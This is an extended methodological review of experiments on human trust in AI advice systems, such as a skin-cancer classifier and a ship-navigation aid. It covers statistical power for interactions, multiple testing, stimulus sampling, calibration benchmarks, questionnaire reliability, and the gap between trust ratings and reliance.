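Detecting a strong crossover, where a cue raises trust in one condition and lowers it in another, takes few participants, provided that the researcher included both conditions. If the cue only works somewhat better in one condition than in the other, the researcher needs a very large sample to detect the difference.

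Researchers often look for an interaction in a follow-up to a study that found an effect. In an example from the statistics blog Data Colada, the first study had 100 people in two groups. If a second factor reduces the effect by 70%, the follow-up needs 800 people to detect the interaction with the same power that the first study had to detect the effect. By the same reasoning, the follow-up would need 400 people even if the second factor eliminated the effect.

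For the graduation task, a researcher would need about 500 people to detect an interaction of half a standard deviation with 80% power. If the first estimate was too high and the true interaction is 0.3 standard deviations, the researcher would need about 1,400.

Testing whether a cue works differently for right and wrong advice can take fewer people when each person sees both kinds. If people's ratings for the two kinds correlate at r, the standard error of the interaction is 2 × √((1 − r)/(1 + r)) times that of the main effect. In the job-applicant experiment, trust ratings for accurate and inaccurate scores correlated at .34, which makes the standard error 1.4 times as large. Detecting an interaction the same size as the main effect would therefore take about twice as many people, instead of four times as many.

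### Interactions found after a null result

Researchers who find no overall effect have a reason to keep analysing, because the explanation may have raised trust only in some groups, such as women, older people or those who dislike computers. But if it had no effect on anyone, ten independent tests of such interactions at the 0.05 level would still have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result. Gelman describes interactions used in this way as an "escape valve" for studies whose main prediction has failed.

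Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) give an example of the kind of result that made them suspicious of their own field. A study with 14 people per group finds that people will pay more for a chocolate bar shown at a 45-degree angle, but only if they score below the median on a personality scale. Their best guess was that researchers were running many analyses and reporting the significant ones, a practice they later named "p-hacking".

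The problem arises even without a deliberate search. A two-factor analysis of variance tests two main effects and an interaction. Cramer, van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues (2015) calculate in *Hidden multiplicity in exploratory multiway ANOVA* that if none of the effects exists and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 14% with two factors, about 30% with three and 54% with four. They also looked at every article published in 2010 in six leading psychology journals. Almost half used such an analysis, and only about 1% of those corrected for the number of tests.

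One recommended remedy is to register the predicted effects before collecting data. Another is the sequential Bonferroni correction. With three p-values, the smallest must be below .05/3, or about .017, the next below .025 and the largest below .05. Testing stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

Spillner and colleagues asked from the start whether the workflow's effect depended on each of their three other factors: explanation, knowledge and experience with AI. The interaction with explanations (p < .01) would remain significant after correction for those three tests, but the one with knowledge (p < .05) might not. In their analysis of how often people agreed with the AI, a model with every interaction showed some significant effects of explanations. These disappeared once they removed the interactions with AI experience, and they sensibly reported the simpler model.

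The job-applicant result needs more caution. Hunsicker and colleagues had predicted that explanations would help people notice inaccurate scores. They found no support for this, then ran an analysis, which they label exploratory, that showed the opposite. In its favour, they had noted before the study that explanations might be convincing, and the analysis tested an obvious question about a factor they had varied rather than one of many personal characteristics. Confirming the result would require predicting it in advance and recruiting enough people to test the interaction.

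## A skin-lesion study in which the cases shown mattered more than the information given

An explanation's effect can also vary from case to case, which is a problem when an experiment uses only a few cases. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 418 people in the UK to one of five introductions to a skin-cancer classifier and one of five packages of cases to judge. The package accounted for about as much of the variation in case-by-case trust ratings as the introduction did, but almost ten times as much of the variation in how closely those ratings matched the classifier's performance.

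### Five introductions and five packages

The classifier estimated whether a mole was melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. For each case, participants saw a close-up photograph, a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a reliability score for how closely the image resembled the classifier's training data, and a heat map of the areas that had most influenced the prediction. Katzke, Yalçıner and colleagues (2025) had developed the system behind the display. Only the introduction varied:

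- *low information*: no examples
- *positive examples*: two predictions made with high confidence
- *negative examples*: two predictions made with low confidence
- *full disclosure*: one of each
- *limitations*: the same as full disclosure, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a lot

Each package had 15 cases. The researchers picked one confident correct prediction, one confident wrong one, one with low confidence and three in which the cues conflicted, such as a melanoma score of 98 with a reliability score of 11. They drew the other nine at random but made sure every package had both missed melanomas and false alarms.

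Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy. The 10% who estimated accuracy best could earn a £1.50 bonus, but no participants saw the true diagnoses. They also answered a 30-item questionnaire about their trust in the whole system, before and after the cases. Ventura and colleagues had preregistered their predictions that the limitations introduction would produce the best calibration and that calibration would improve with experience.

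### What the introductions changed

The researchers used mixed-effects models. Such a model estimates fixed effects, here the differences between introductions, together with random effects, here the variation between packages. Average case-by-case trust varied between packages with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, and between people who saw the same package with a standard deviation of 12.2 points. The package's share of the variation is therefore:

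3.2² / (3.2² + 12.2²) = 6.4%

Adding the introductions explained another 5.4%. The table gives the models' estimates of average trust, with the questionnaire converted to the same 100-point scale.

| Introduction | Case-by-case trust | Questionnaire after the task |
|---|---|---|
| Low information | 66.8 | 68.5 |
| Positive examples | 69.8 | 72.1 |
| Negative examples | 71.3 | 73.9 |
| Full disclosure | 71.2 | 75.8 |
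| Limitations | 73.1 | 75.2 |

People who saw small changes to a photograph disrupt the classifier gave it the highest case-by-case ratings. Their average was 6.3 points above the low-information group's (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 11). The difference was still 5.7 points (p = .027) after the researchers adjusted for things like knowledge of AI and general willingness to trust it. On the questionnaire, the same adjustment reduced the difference from 6.8 points to 4.4, which was not significant (p = .115).

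Ventura and colleagues also scored calibration by measuring how far each person's ratings were from six benchmarks of the classifier's performance. After adjustment, the limitations and low-information groups differed significantly on three of the six benchmarks for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy, but on none for the questionnaire. They conclude that only disclosing limitations reliably affected calibration, and only in the case-by-case ratings.

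"Reliably" seems too strong. The limitations group saw the demonstration in addition to everything the full-disclosure group saw, so comparing these two groups is the best way to isolate the demonstration's effect. Their trust ratings differed by 1.9 points (p = .42), with an interval from about −3 to 7. The study gives some evidence that a fuller introduction raised trust compared with a minimal one, but little evidence that the limitations themselves caused the increase.

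### What a calibration score measures

A calibration score compares trust with a benchmark. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for trust calibration, subtracts an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness from an estimate of the person's trust. If the size of the gap exceeds a threshold, a positive gap is labeled overtrust and a negative one undertrust. Designers can lower the threshold for riskier uses.

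Whether someone trusts a classifier too much or too little can depend on the benchmark. Suppose five of 15 moles are melanomas, and a classifier catches three of them and raises one false alarm. Its accuracy is 12/15, or 80%. Its precision, the share of its melanoma warnings that are right, is 75%. Its recall, the share of melanomas that it catches, is 60%. Someone whose trust averages 70 trusts this classifier too little if the benchmark is accuracy and too much if it is recall. An introduction that raised their trust to 76 would improve their calibration to accuracy but worsen their calibration to recall. Ventura and colleagues used all three benchmarks. Recall may be the most relevant for patients, who have more to fear from a missed melanoma than from a false alarm.

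Ventura and colleagues also looked for the benchmark that best matched people's ratings, counting a match when the two did not differ significantly. Case-by-case trust matched only the accuracy of the cases people had seen. But imprecise ratings would pass this test against almost any benchmark, and the researchers themselves suspect that the match was a coincidence.

The benchmark also affects how much the package seems to matter:

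| Measure | Package: ratings | Introduction: ratings | Package: calibration | Introduction: calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 0.2% | 2.4% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| Case-by-case trust | 6.4% | 5.4% | 30.6% | 3.2% |
| Estimated accuracy | 6.8% | 5.0% | 33.1% | 3.1% |

The calibration figures are averages over the six benchmarks, and the introduction's share is the amount it added to the package's share. Most of the benchmarks are properties of the package, so I don't think the jump from 6.4% to 30.6% supports Ventura and colleagues' interpretation that participants noticed how good the predictions in their package were.

 

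Suppose the classifier is right in 60% of the cases in one package and 75% in another, and everyone reports trust of 70 whichever package they see. The package then explains none of the variation in trust but all of the variation in calibration, because everyone is off by 10 points with the first package and by 5 with the second. If people's trust had matched the classifier's accuracy exactly, the package would have explained a lot of the variation in trust and none in calibration.

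The 6.4% is therefore better evidence that the cases affected people's trust, though it doesn't show that better packages earned higher ratings. It is also imprecise, because it comes from only five packages. By a rough calculation, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to more than a third. Other studies have this problem too. In their survey of the field, *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) found that the way researchers measure calibration often limits what they can conclude about an intervention.

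### Learning over 15 cases

Trust fell by about 0.2 points per case (p = .007), or roughly 3 points over the session. When Ventura and colleagues added the introductions to the model, the estimate was still 0.2 points per case, but its standard error grew and the decline was no longer significant (p = .134). They concluded that experience no longer explained the change. But the estimate in the second model describes only the limitations group, about a fifth of the participants, so it was bound to be less precise.

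A small fall in average trust doesn't show whether calibration got better or worse. The researchers tried to model calibration over time, but the models didn't produce reliable estimates, so they reported none. Without those estimates, their finding of "no evidence" that calibration improved doesn't show that people failed to learn.

The study also gave participants little to learn from. They could notice that the heat map looked odd or that two scores conflicted, but they could never find out whether the prediction was wrong. People can learn to correct for a misleading AI in other circumstances. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants who worked with an overconfident AI initially believed 62% of its wrong answers. By the late trials they believed only 19%, and they still accepted 92% of the right ones.

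### Cases are a sample too

Researchers usually want to draw conclusions about people and cases beyond those in the experiment. Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, describe what happens when researchers sample people but not cases. Several studies had compared how credible jurors found child and adult witnesses, typically by filming one child and one adult reading the same script. Some found the child less credible, some more credible, and others found no difference. Wells and two colleagues then filmed 42 witnesses, 14 in each of three age groups. Credibility varied much more within an age group than between groups, so the earlier results had depended on which child and which adult the researchers filmed.

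Trust experiments have a milder version of this problem. If both groups see the same cases, a difficult case is equally difficult for both and doesn't bias the comparison. But the cue's effect may still differ between cases, and one striking error can then decide the result. Suppose a heat map raises trust slightly in 14 ordinary cases. In the fifteenth, it reveals that the classifier based its prediction on a ruler at the edge of the photograph:

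| Cases | Trust without heat map | Trust with heat map | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 ordinary cases | 72 | 75 | +3 |
| 1 striking error | 60 | 18 | −42 |
| Average of all 15 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 0 |

With this set of cases, the heat map's average effect on trust is zero, however many people take part. The heat map raises trust by 3 points if the researcher replaces the ruler case with an ordinary one, and lowers it by 3 points if the set contains two errors like the ruler case.

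Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, recommend treating cases as a random factor, meaning a sample from all the cases that the researcher could have used. A simplified model of one rating is:

rating = overall average + cue + person + case + (cue × case) + noise

The term in brackets is the difference between the cue's effect in this case and its average effect. Researchers who average each person's ratings and then compare the groups leave this term out, so their confidence interval is too narrow for claims about new cases. Leaving it out makes false positives more likely, so it can't explain a null result, but it can make a null result look far more general than it is.

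It also puts a ceiling on statistical power. Suppose a cue raises trust by 3 points on average, and its effect varies between cases with a standard deviation of 10. With 15 cases, the choice of cases alone gives the estimate a standard error of 10/√15, or 2.6 points. Even with an unlimited number of participants, power would be:

| Cases | Maximum power |
|---|---|
| 15 | About 20% |
| 45 | About 50% |
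| 100 | About 85% |
| 150 | About 95% |

By this standard, the eight patrol decisions in the policing experiment and the six job applicants were very small samples. Judd and colleagues cite a meta-analysis from another field in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 targets for them to judge.

A whole literature can depend on one set of materials. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* gives the example of the "risky shift", the supposed tendency of groups to take more risks than individuals. Almost all of the research used the same set, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative.

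Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, disagrees with this emphasis on large samples of cases. He argues that five to ten can be more than enough if researchers choose them carefully to rule out other explanations and then look at each case instead of relying on the average. In one of his examples, students chose partners for a task from photographs. On average, pose seemed to make no difference for Black partners, whom students chose 23% of the time in one pose and 22% in the other. But students chose one of these men 47% of the time in a constricted pose and 13% in an expansive one, and about half of the individual effects were significant.

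His advice suits a researcher who wants to know why a heat map changes trust, because a few well-chosen errors could show why. It is less helpful for testing the claim that heat maps don't change trust in skin-cancer software, because that claim is about cases in general. Plotting the results for each case is useful either way, and would have made the ruler's effect obvious in the invented example.

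### How different the introductions were

Ventura and colleagues call the differences between their introductions subtle. All participants read about the benefits and risks of medical AI, watched part of a video on recognising melanoma, and learned how the display worked. They could practise by switching between predictions, which people typically did 13 times, so the "no examples" group had probably seen several examples before the task began. Every case also came with a reliability score that flagged uncertain predictions.

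The limitations group scored higher on the manipulation check, averaging 3.99 out of 5 compared with 3.40 for the other four groups together (p < .001), a gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation. But the check had only two questions, and its reliability was low (omega = .41). Omega estimates the share of variation in a combined score that reflects what the questions have in common, so more than half of the variation here was noise or specific to one question.

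Low reliability usually makes a real difference look smaller, so the limitations introduction did change how people answered, but it is less clear what they had understood. The check also compared the limitations group with everyone else, so it can't show whether people noticed the difference between positive and negative examples.

The study's clearest null result concerns the type of example. Average trust was 1.5 points higher after negative examples than after positive ones, with an interval from roughly −3 to 6. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the type of example had no effect "at all". The interval does make a very large effect unlikely, but the contrast consisted of two examples, followed by 15 cases that could easily have outweighed them. The null result applies only to that weak contrast, and can't show that people would ignore a clear warning that the classifier misses four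 melanomas in ten.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* summarises a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a model's stated accuracy, and the accuracy people observed, affected trust substantially more than its confidence scores did. But in an experiment led by Schulz, telling trainee family doctors beforehand that an AI performed well or badly did not significantly affect how accurately they diagnosed skin lesions or how often they changed their diagnosis. The AI's advice itself did help them, and they could tell good advice from bad.

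A researcher could test the strongest realistic warning first. If it has no effect, weaker ones are unlikely to work. If it works, later experiments can find out how much of it people need.

### Three ratings that were almost the same

Trustworthiness, unlike trust, is a property of the system. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) describes an influential theory in which people base their trust on three signs of trustworthiness: ability, benevolence and integrity. Participants in the skin-lesion study barely separated trust from trustworthiness. Their ratings of the two correlated at .93, and estimated accuracy correlated at .91 with trustworthiness and .87 with trust. Ventura and colleagues merged trust and trustworthiness into one measure.

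A single slider labelled "trust" may therefore measure little more than whether the prediction looks right to people, as the Glasgow ratings also suggested. A null result on it would then show that the cue didn't change how accurate people thought the predictions were, but not whether it changed their willingness to depend on the system.

People may be able to tell the concepts apart despite the correlations. The ratings could be similar because accuracy is a good reason to trust a prediction, the bonus encouraged people to think about accuracy, and people used three similar sliders for each case. A better test would give people a reason to rate the concepts differently. For instance, they could judge two equally accurate classifiers, one whose errors are mostly false alarms and one whose errors are mostly missed cancers. If they trusted both equally, the trust slider would add very little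 information.

The package explained almost none of the variation in scores on the longer, 30-item questionnaire, but people's general willingness to trust AI explained a good deal. Each extra point on the five-point scale for that willingness went with about 9 more points on the questionnaire, compared with about 3 on the case-by-case ratings. The questionnaire may be the more dependable measure of someone's overall attitude, but it seems poorly suited to detecting how 15 cases changed it.

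### Getting more from the same participants

In the study, 418 participants each rated 15 predictions, for a total of 6,270 ratings. Drawing each person's 15 cases at random from a pool of 150 would have given every case about 42 raters without adding to anyone's work. Judd and colleagues point out that, for the same number of responses, giving each participant different cases is always statistically more powerful than giving everyone the same ones. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* cites simulations suggesting that detecting smaller effects may take more than 100 stimuli, which is too many for one person to judge without tiring.

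When cases take a lot of work to prepare, a good compromise is to divide them into several packages and have a different group of participants judge each one. The skin-lesion study did this, which is a real strength. In an example from Judd and colleagues, splitting 30 people into three groups of ten, each with its own set of 15 cases, covers 45 cases instead of the 15 covered when everyone judges the same set.

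Using fewer introductions would also help. With five groups of about 84 people, the study has 80% power to detect a difference of d = 0.43 between any two groups, before allowing for variation between cases. With two groups of 209, it would have the same power to detect d = 0.27, and the researchers could make the two introductions as different as possible.

Finally, researchers need to score calibration case by case. Suppose a classifier is right in 10 of 15 cases. One participant rates their trust in every prediction at 67. Another rates the right ones 90 and the wrong ones 20, which also averages 67. Both look well calibrated if the researcher only compares their average rating with the classifier's accuracy, but only the second can tell which predictions to trust. Separate averages for right and wrong predictions would reveal the difference.

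*Learning to Trust* uses a more detailed score, the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins by the AI's stated confidence, and then adds up:

(share of predictions in the bin) × |AI's actual accuracy − share that people believed|

If the AI is right in 60% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence, and people believe 85% of them, that bin adds a gap of 25 points to the score, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. The score would reflect the first participant's mistake if the classifier's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. With only 15 cases per person, most bins would hold one or two predictions, so researchers would have to pool many people's ratings to get a stable result.

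## A ship-navigation aid: when trust ratings and behaviour disagree

Participants in the skin-lesion study rated a classifier but never had to act on its advice. When researchers measure both ratings and behaviour, a cue can seem to affect one but not the other. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) measured both in two experiments with a simulated ship. The confidence display they tested did not significantly change either.

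### Steering around another ship

Psychology students steered a ship on a screen while a second ship approached. They had learned a navigation rule that requires the ship giving way to pass behind the other, which here usually meant turning right. Sixteen seconds into each trial, an aid called Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course, and the student had eight seconds to choose a manoeuvre. Afterwards the student saw a score for safety, efficiency and compliance with the rules. Safety was the "miss distance", the smallest gap between the ships, in pixels.

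Experiment 1 had 72 students and 40 trials, 32 of which required a turn. Caskade recommended the wrong direction in four of those 32, so it was right 87.5% of the time. All the students were told in the instructions that Caskade took safety, efficiency and the collision rules into account. When it correctly advised a left turn, against the usual rule, they followed it 61% of the time. The figure was 48% in an earlier study, in which the aid had not considered the rules. Pharmer and colleagues attribute the difference to the more informative instructions.

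That comparison is weak because participants were not randomly assigned between the two experiments. The aid and the scoring had also changed to take the rules into account, so the instructions may not have caused the difference. The article also gives two sets of figures for the earlier study. Compliance for left turns is 48% in the results section but 63% in the introduction, and the higher figure would mean that compliance fell slightly in the later one. The article is also inconsistent about safety, reporting an improvement in the results section but none in the general discussion.

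Experiment 2 is more informative because it had its own control group. Half of its 56 students saw Caskade's confidence beside each recommendation and half did not. Caskade was less accurate this time, with 24 of 32 turn recommendations correct (75%), and it made more errors on harder problems:

| Difficulty | Turn trials | Confidence shown | Aid was right | Students followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
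| Easy | 9 | 75–80% | 100% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 11 | 70–74% | 73% | 73.4% |
| Hard | 12 | 65–69% | 59% | 64.3% |

The last column combines both groups. The display made little difference to any of the main measures:

| Measure | With confidence | Without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed turn advice | 75.3% | 72.2% | .5 |
| Followed wrong advice | 60.6% | 51.3% | .27 |
| Miss distance when the advice was right | 50.0 | 47.8 | .47 |
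| Rated trust (1 to 10) | 7.24 | 8.10 | .23 |

The published test for compliance implies a 95% confidence interval from about −8 to 14 percentage points. Pharmer and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of 0.32, which is modest evidence that the display had no effect. The data were about three times as likely under that hypothesis as under the alternative they tested.

The trust result is even less certain. The degrees of freedom show that the test included only about 42 of the 56 students. The interval runs from a fall of 2.3 points to a rise of 0.6. The observed difference (d = 0.38) is about as large as the average effect in research on explanations, but in the opposite direction. With 21 people per group, the experiment had only about a 25% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.4. Pharmer and colleagues conclude that the display had no effect on trust, which is a much stronger claim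 than these data can support.

The display also gave students little reason to behave differently. It ranked the problems correctly but understated the differences between them, showing 75–80% confidence for advice that was always right. Because the displayed confidence never fell below 65%, a student who believed it should have followed the advice every time, unless they were surer of their own judgement. A display that ranged from 59% to 100%, as the aid's accuracy did, would have been a stronger test.

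The null result for safety is also hard to interpret because, across all turn trials, the miss distance barely depended on whether students followed the advice (49 pixels against 48 for left turns, and 58 against 61 for right turns). Extra compliance could therefore hardly have made them safer. The article reports that when the advice was wrong, students who followed it passed at 56 to 58 pixels and those who rejected it at only 21. Bad advice should produce the opposite pattern, so the article may have swapped the two rows.

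### How closely trust and reliance go together

In Experiment 1, students who trusted the aid more also tended to follow it more, with a correlation of .45. In Experiment 2, the correlation was .59 with the display and .67 without it. Squaring these correlations shows that trust ratings accounted for 20%, 35% and 45% of the variation in how much students followed the aid. Pharmer and colleagues call the relationship relatively weak, but 35% and 45% are quite high for one short questionnaire and one behaviour.

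These correlations are high compared with those in other studies. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed the literature and found that people who trusted automation more were not necessarily more likely to depend on it. An earlier version of the review appeared in Patton's doctoral thesis, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023). It gives an average correlation of .15, which means that trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in dependence. The 25 correlations in that average ranged from −.23 to .71, and the largest came from a sample of only six people.

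A low correlation matters for anyone planning an experiment. Suppose that a cue raises trust by d = 0.4 and affects behaviour only through trust. If the correlation reflects the causal effect of trust on behaviour, the expected effect on behaviour is:

effect on trust × correlation between trust and behaviour

If trust ratings and behaviour correlate at .6, the effect on behaviour is d = 0.24, and detecting it with 80% power takes about 270 people per group. If they correlate at .15, the effect is d = 0.06, which takes about 4,400 per group. Detecting the effect on trust takes 98 per group. An experiment with plenty of participants to detect a difference in questionnaire ratings can therefore have far too few to detect the difference in behaviour.

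Correlations between people don't show what happens when conditions change, which is what an experimenter wants to know. Patton and Wickens also examined studies that varied the automation's reliability, and found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. Nobody has shown that the same ratio holds for explanations. If it does, a cue that raises trust by d = 0.4 will raise reliance by about d = 0.2, and a study of reliance will need four times as many people as a study of trust.

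### Experiments in which the measures gave different verdicts

In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) asked people to find the one hostile ship among six. Participants moved their own ship step by step and watched how the others responded. The hostile ship either hunted the participant by closing in or shadowed them by copying their movements. From the sixth move, an aid highlighted the most likely suspect in yellow, and it was right 87% of the time. Half the participants also saw a sentence explaining why, such as how many of the last 15 moves the ship had spent shadowing them.

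The analysis included 126 people. Those who saw the reasons rated their trust at 5.49 out of 7, against 5.03 for the others (d = 0.37). They followed the aid on 88% of trials, against 86% for the others (d = 0.18, p = .30). Inattention is unlikely to explain the small difference in behaviour, because participants paused for 2.3 seconds when the sentence first appeared, compared with 1.7 seconds on the previous move.

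The results do not establish that the explanation affected trust but not behaviour, because the study did not test whether the two effects differ. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.18. Even if trust and compliance correlated at .6, the difference of 0.19 between the effects would be only about 1.2 standard errors from zero. The results fit a cue that changes only trust, but they fit equally well a cue that also changes behaviour, by half as much.

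The trust result is fragile too. The reported t of 2.08 gives a p-value of .04, and the researchers tested many other outcomes, including accuracy, the number of moves and performance after they removed the aid, none of which differed significantly between the groups.

*The Effect of Explanations on Trust in an Assistance System* (2021) reports the same pattern from 40 people who used a public transport assistant in virtual reality. Explanations significantly raised trust as measured by a questionnaire, but not as measured by behaviour. With about 20 people per group, a study has only a 34% chance of detecting an effect as large as d = 0.5, so the behavioural result is very weak evidence that explanations don't affect behaviour. The questionnaire effect is probably overestimated, as significant effects from small samples tend to be.

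In a third experiment, the explanation seemed to affect behaviour but not ratings. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, had 60 people play the video game Snake while a small robot crossed a map beside them. Participants had to press a button whenever the robot entered a certain type of square. Half also learned that the robot's programmers had designed it to avoid those squares. Rosenthal and Carter reasoned that people who trust a robot will leave it alone and get on with their own work, so faster and better play would indicate more trust.

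The survey picked up participants' reactions to the robot's errors, which contradicts the claim in the article's introduction that the game picked up reactions the survey missed. After an error, participants gave significantly lower ratings for trust, confidence, dependability and reliability (all p < .0001). Their key presses also slowed around the time of an error, but the evidence for this was weaker (p = .029), and the drop in the number of presses was not significant (p = .080).

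The survey missed a possible early benefit of the explanation. On the first two maps, people who received it pressed more keys and lost fewer games, but this advantage was gone by the third map. The interactions between explanation and map were significant (p = .045 for key presses and .014 for lost games), but the groups did not differ significantly on any single map. Averaged over all three maps, the explanation had no significant effect on the game or on rated trust.

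| Study | People | Effect of the cue on rated trust | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmer and colleagues, Experiment 2 | 56 | Not significant (lower with the cue) | Not significant |
| Patton and colleagues | 126 | Significant rise | Not significant |
| *The Effect of Explanations on Trust in an Assistance System* | 40 | Significant rise | Not significant |
| Rosenthal and Carter | 60 | Not significant | Significant only as an interaction |

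### How a questionnaire can hide an effect

Every questionnaire score contains some noise. Someone may misread a statement, or hesitate between 5 and 6 and pick one at random. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Noise widens the spread of the scores without changing the average difference between groups, so it shrinks Cohen's d:

observed d = true d × √reliability

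The required sample grows in proportion to 1/reliability. For a true effect of d = 0.4:

| Reliability | Observed effect | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.40 | 98 |
| .94 | 0.39 | 104 |
| .70 | 0.33 | 140 |
| .41 | 0.26 | 239 |

The last row uses the reliability of the two-question manipulation check in the skin-lesion study. The second row uses the reliability of the trust statements in the field's most common questionnaire, which Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000. People rate each of the questionnaire's 12 statements, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am wary of the system", from 1 to 7.

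Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the Jian scale on 1,485 people. Each person watched one video of a chatbot and one of an automated car. The AI worked well in one video and failed in the other, for instance by saying that the sky is brown. The scale's reliability was .94 for the seven trust statements and .88 for the five distrust statements.

These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers pooled ratings of good and bad systems, which made the real differences between ratings unusually large compared with the noise. In an experiment where everyone uses the same aid, the same amount of noise would give a reliability of about .89 for trust and .79 for distrust. Those values are still high enough to make noise a poor explanation for a null result on the Jian scale. Noise is a more plausible explanation with a home-made question, although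 the hostile-ship experiment detected a difference with a single one.

Noise also weakens correlations, and here it comes from both measures:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of trust × reliability of behaviour)

If the reliability in the first ship-steering experiment were .6 for the trust ratings and .8 for compliance, the observed correlation of .45 would imply a true correlation of .65. The same correction raises the average correlation of .15 in Patton's thesis to only .22. Noisy measures may therefore explain part of the gap between trust and reliance, but probably not most of it.

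The scoring method can also hide an effect. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so researchers often reverse the five distrust scores and average all 12 items. Scharowski and colleagues found that a one-dimensional model fitted the answers poorly and that a model with separate dimensions for trust and distrust fitted better, though it still missed one of the usual standards. The two scores correlated at −.70, whereas Jian and colleagues had reported about −.95.

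Suppose an explanation gives people good reasons to rely on a system and also reveals a worrying flaw. Trust rises by 0.30 points and distrust by 0.42. The combined score then changes by:

(7 × 0.30 − 5 × 0.42) / 12 = 0

Separate scores would reveal both changes, so Scharowski and colleagues advise against combining them, though they acknowledge that the two dimensions might be an artefact of mixing positive and negative statements. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two dimensions but still judged the overall score fit for use. While the experts disagree, reporting both the separate and overall scores seems sensible, provided the researcher says beforehand which is the main result.

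Some trust-scale statements suit one machine better than another. "The system provides security" makes sense for an alarm but is odd for a program that labels photographs. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) points out that certain trust scales are so tied to one experiment that most of their items don't apply to explainable AI. In the data collected by McGrath and colleagues, "I am familiar with the system" had the weakest correlation with the overall score on the Jian scale, at .33 to .39. There is no obvious reason why an explanation would change someone's answer to a statement like that, so including it dilutes any effect on the overall score.

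Researchers often adapt a scale by replacing "the system" with "the AI" or the name of a product. Even small changes in wording can affect the answers, but few researchers check the scale again. Scharowski and colleagues made this substitution, and their results are somewhat reassuring, at least for chatbots and automated cars.

Ratings can also understate an increase in trust when many people already give the highest score. In the control group of the second ship experiment, trust averaged 8.10 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 2.40, so a rating one standard deviation above the average would have been off the scale. Some of those students had probably given the highest rating already. If 40% of people start at the top and a cue raises everyone else's rating by half a point, the average rises by only 0.3. This ceiling effect can't explain the experiment's result, though, because the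 students who saw the confidence display gave lower ratings and had plenty of room to give higher ones.

Most researchers give the Jian scale only once, at the end. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, for example, participants rated their trust after a two-and-a-half-hour session. Their ratings correlated strongly with how usable they found the system, so they may partly have been rating the whole experience. A final rating would also make it hard to detect an effect that fades as people get used to a machine, as the effect of the robot's explanation may have.

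Some participants also never complete the final questionnaire. In *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, an experiment on a weather aid for pilots, 27 participants never clicked the link to the trust scale. If people who dislike an aid are more likely to leave early, the remaining ratings will be too favourable, and a cue that keeps them in the study could appear to lower trust.

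Asking more often would interrupt the task, because the scale has 12 statements. McGrath and colleagues therefore created a version with three, covering people's confidence in the system, its reliability and whether they can trust it. They gave people a short story in which a virtual assistant had previously recommended either a good phone plan or a bad one. The short scale produced a larger difference between the stories than the full scale did (d = 2.1 against 1.6). In a second test, about whether the assistant was honest, the figures were 1.9 and 1.8.

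The short scale looks promising for repeated use. But different people completed the two versions, with about 45 people per story, so its apparent advantage could be chance. The differences between the stories were also far larger than those in research on explanations. A scale that can distinguish a helpful assistant from one that has just cost its user money may still be unable to detect a rise of d = 0.3. Neither this study nor the one by Scharowski and colleagues settled that question or tested whether the ratings predict what people do with a real system.

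### How behaviour can mislead

Researchers have to infer trust from behaviour, even though behaviour seems more objective than a rating. The ship experiments show that factors other than trust can strongly affect it. In Experiment 2, students followed 82% of recommendations to turn right and 70% of recommendations to turn left. The advice came from the same aid in the same session, so the most likely reason for the gap is the rule they had learned about passing behind. The gap of about 12 percentage points was four times the effect of the confidence display.

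Difficulty affected compliance too. Pharmer and colleagues predicted that students would rely on the aid more when a problem was hard, but the students followed it less. The researchers suggest that students noticed its errors on hard problems and lost trust. This is plausible, but they asked about trust only once, at the end, so they have no evidence that it varied with difficulty. Students might simply have disagreed with the aid more often on hard problems because more of its advice was wrong.

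Some compliance involves no reliance at all. Suppose an aid is right on 75% of left-or-right decisions, and a person who ignores it completely is right on 70%. If their errors are unrelated, they will still agree on:

0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 60%

of trials. A compliance rate of 75% therefore represents much less reliance than it appears to. A cue that helps people do the task themselves can also raise their agreement with a good aid without changing how much they depend on it.

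Workload can also cause reliance to differ from trust. An operator with too much to do may accept advice they don't trust because they have no time to check it. Patton notes that dependence usually increases as tasks demand more attention, though some studies have found the opposite. Self-confidence also affects reliance. In the thesis's first experiment, a warehouse management task, people used the automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves. An explanation that teaches people how to do the task might raise both trust and self-confidence, and so leave their use of the automation unchanged.

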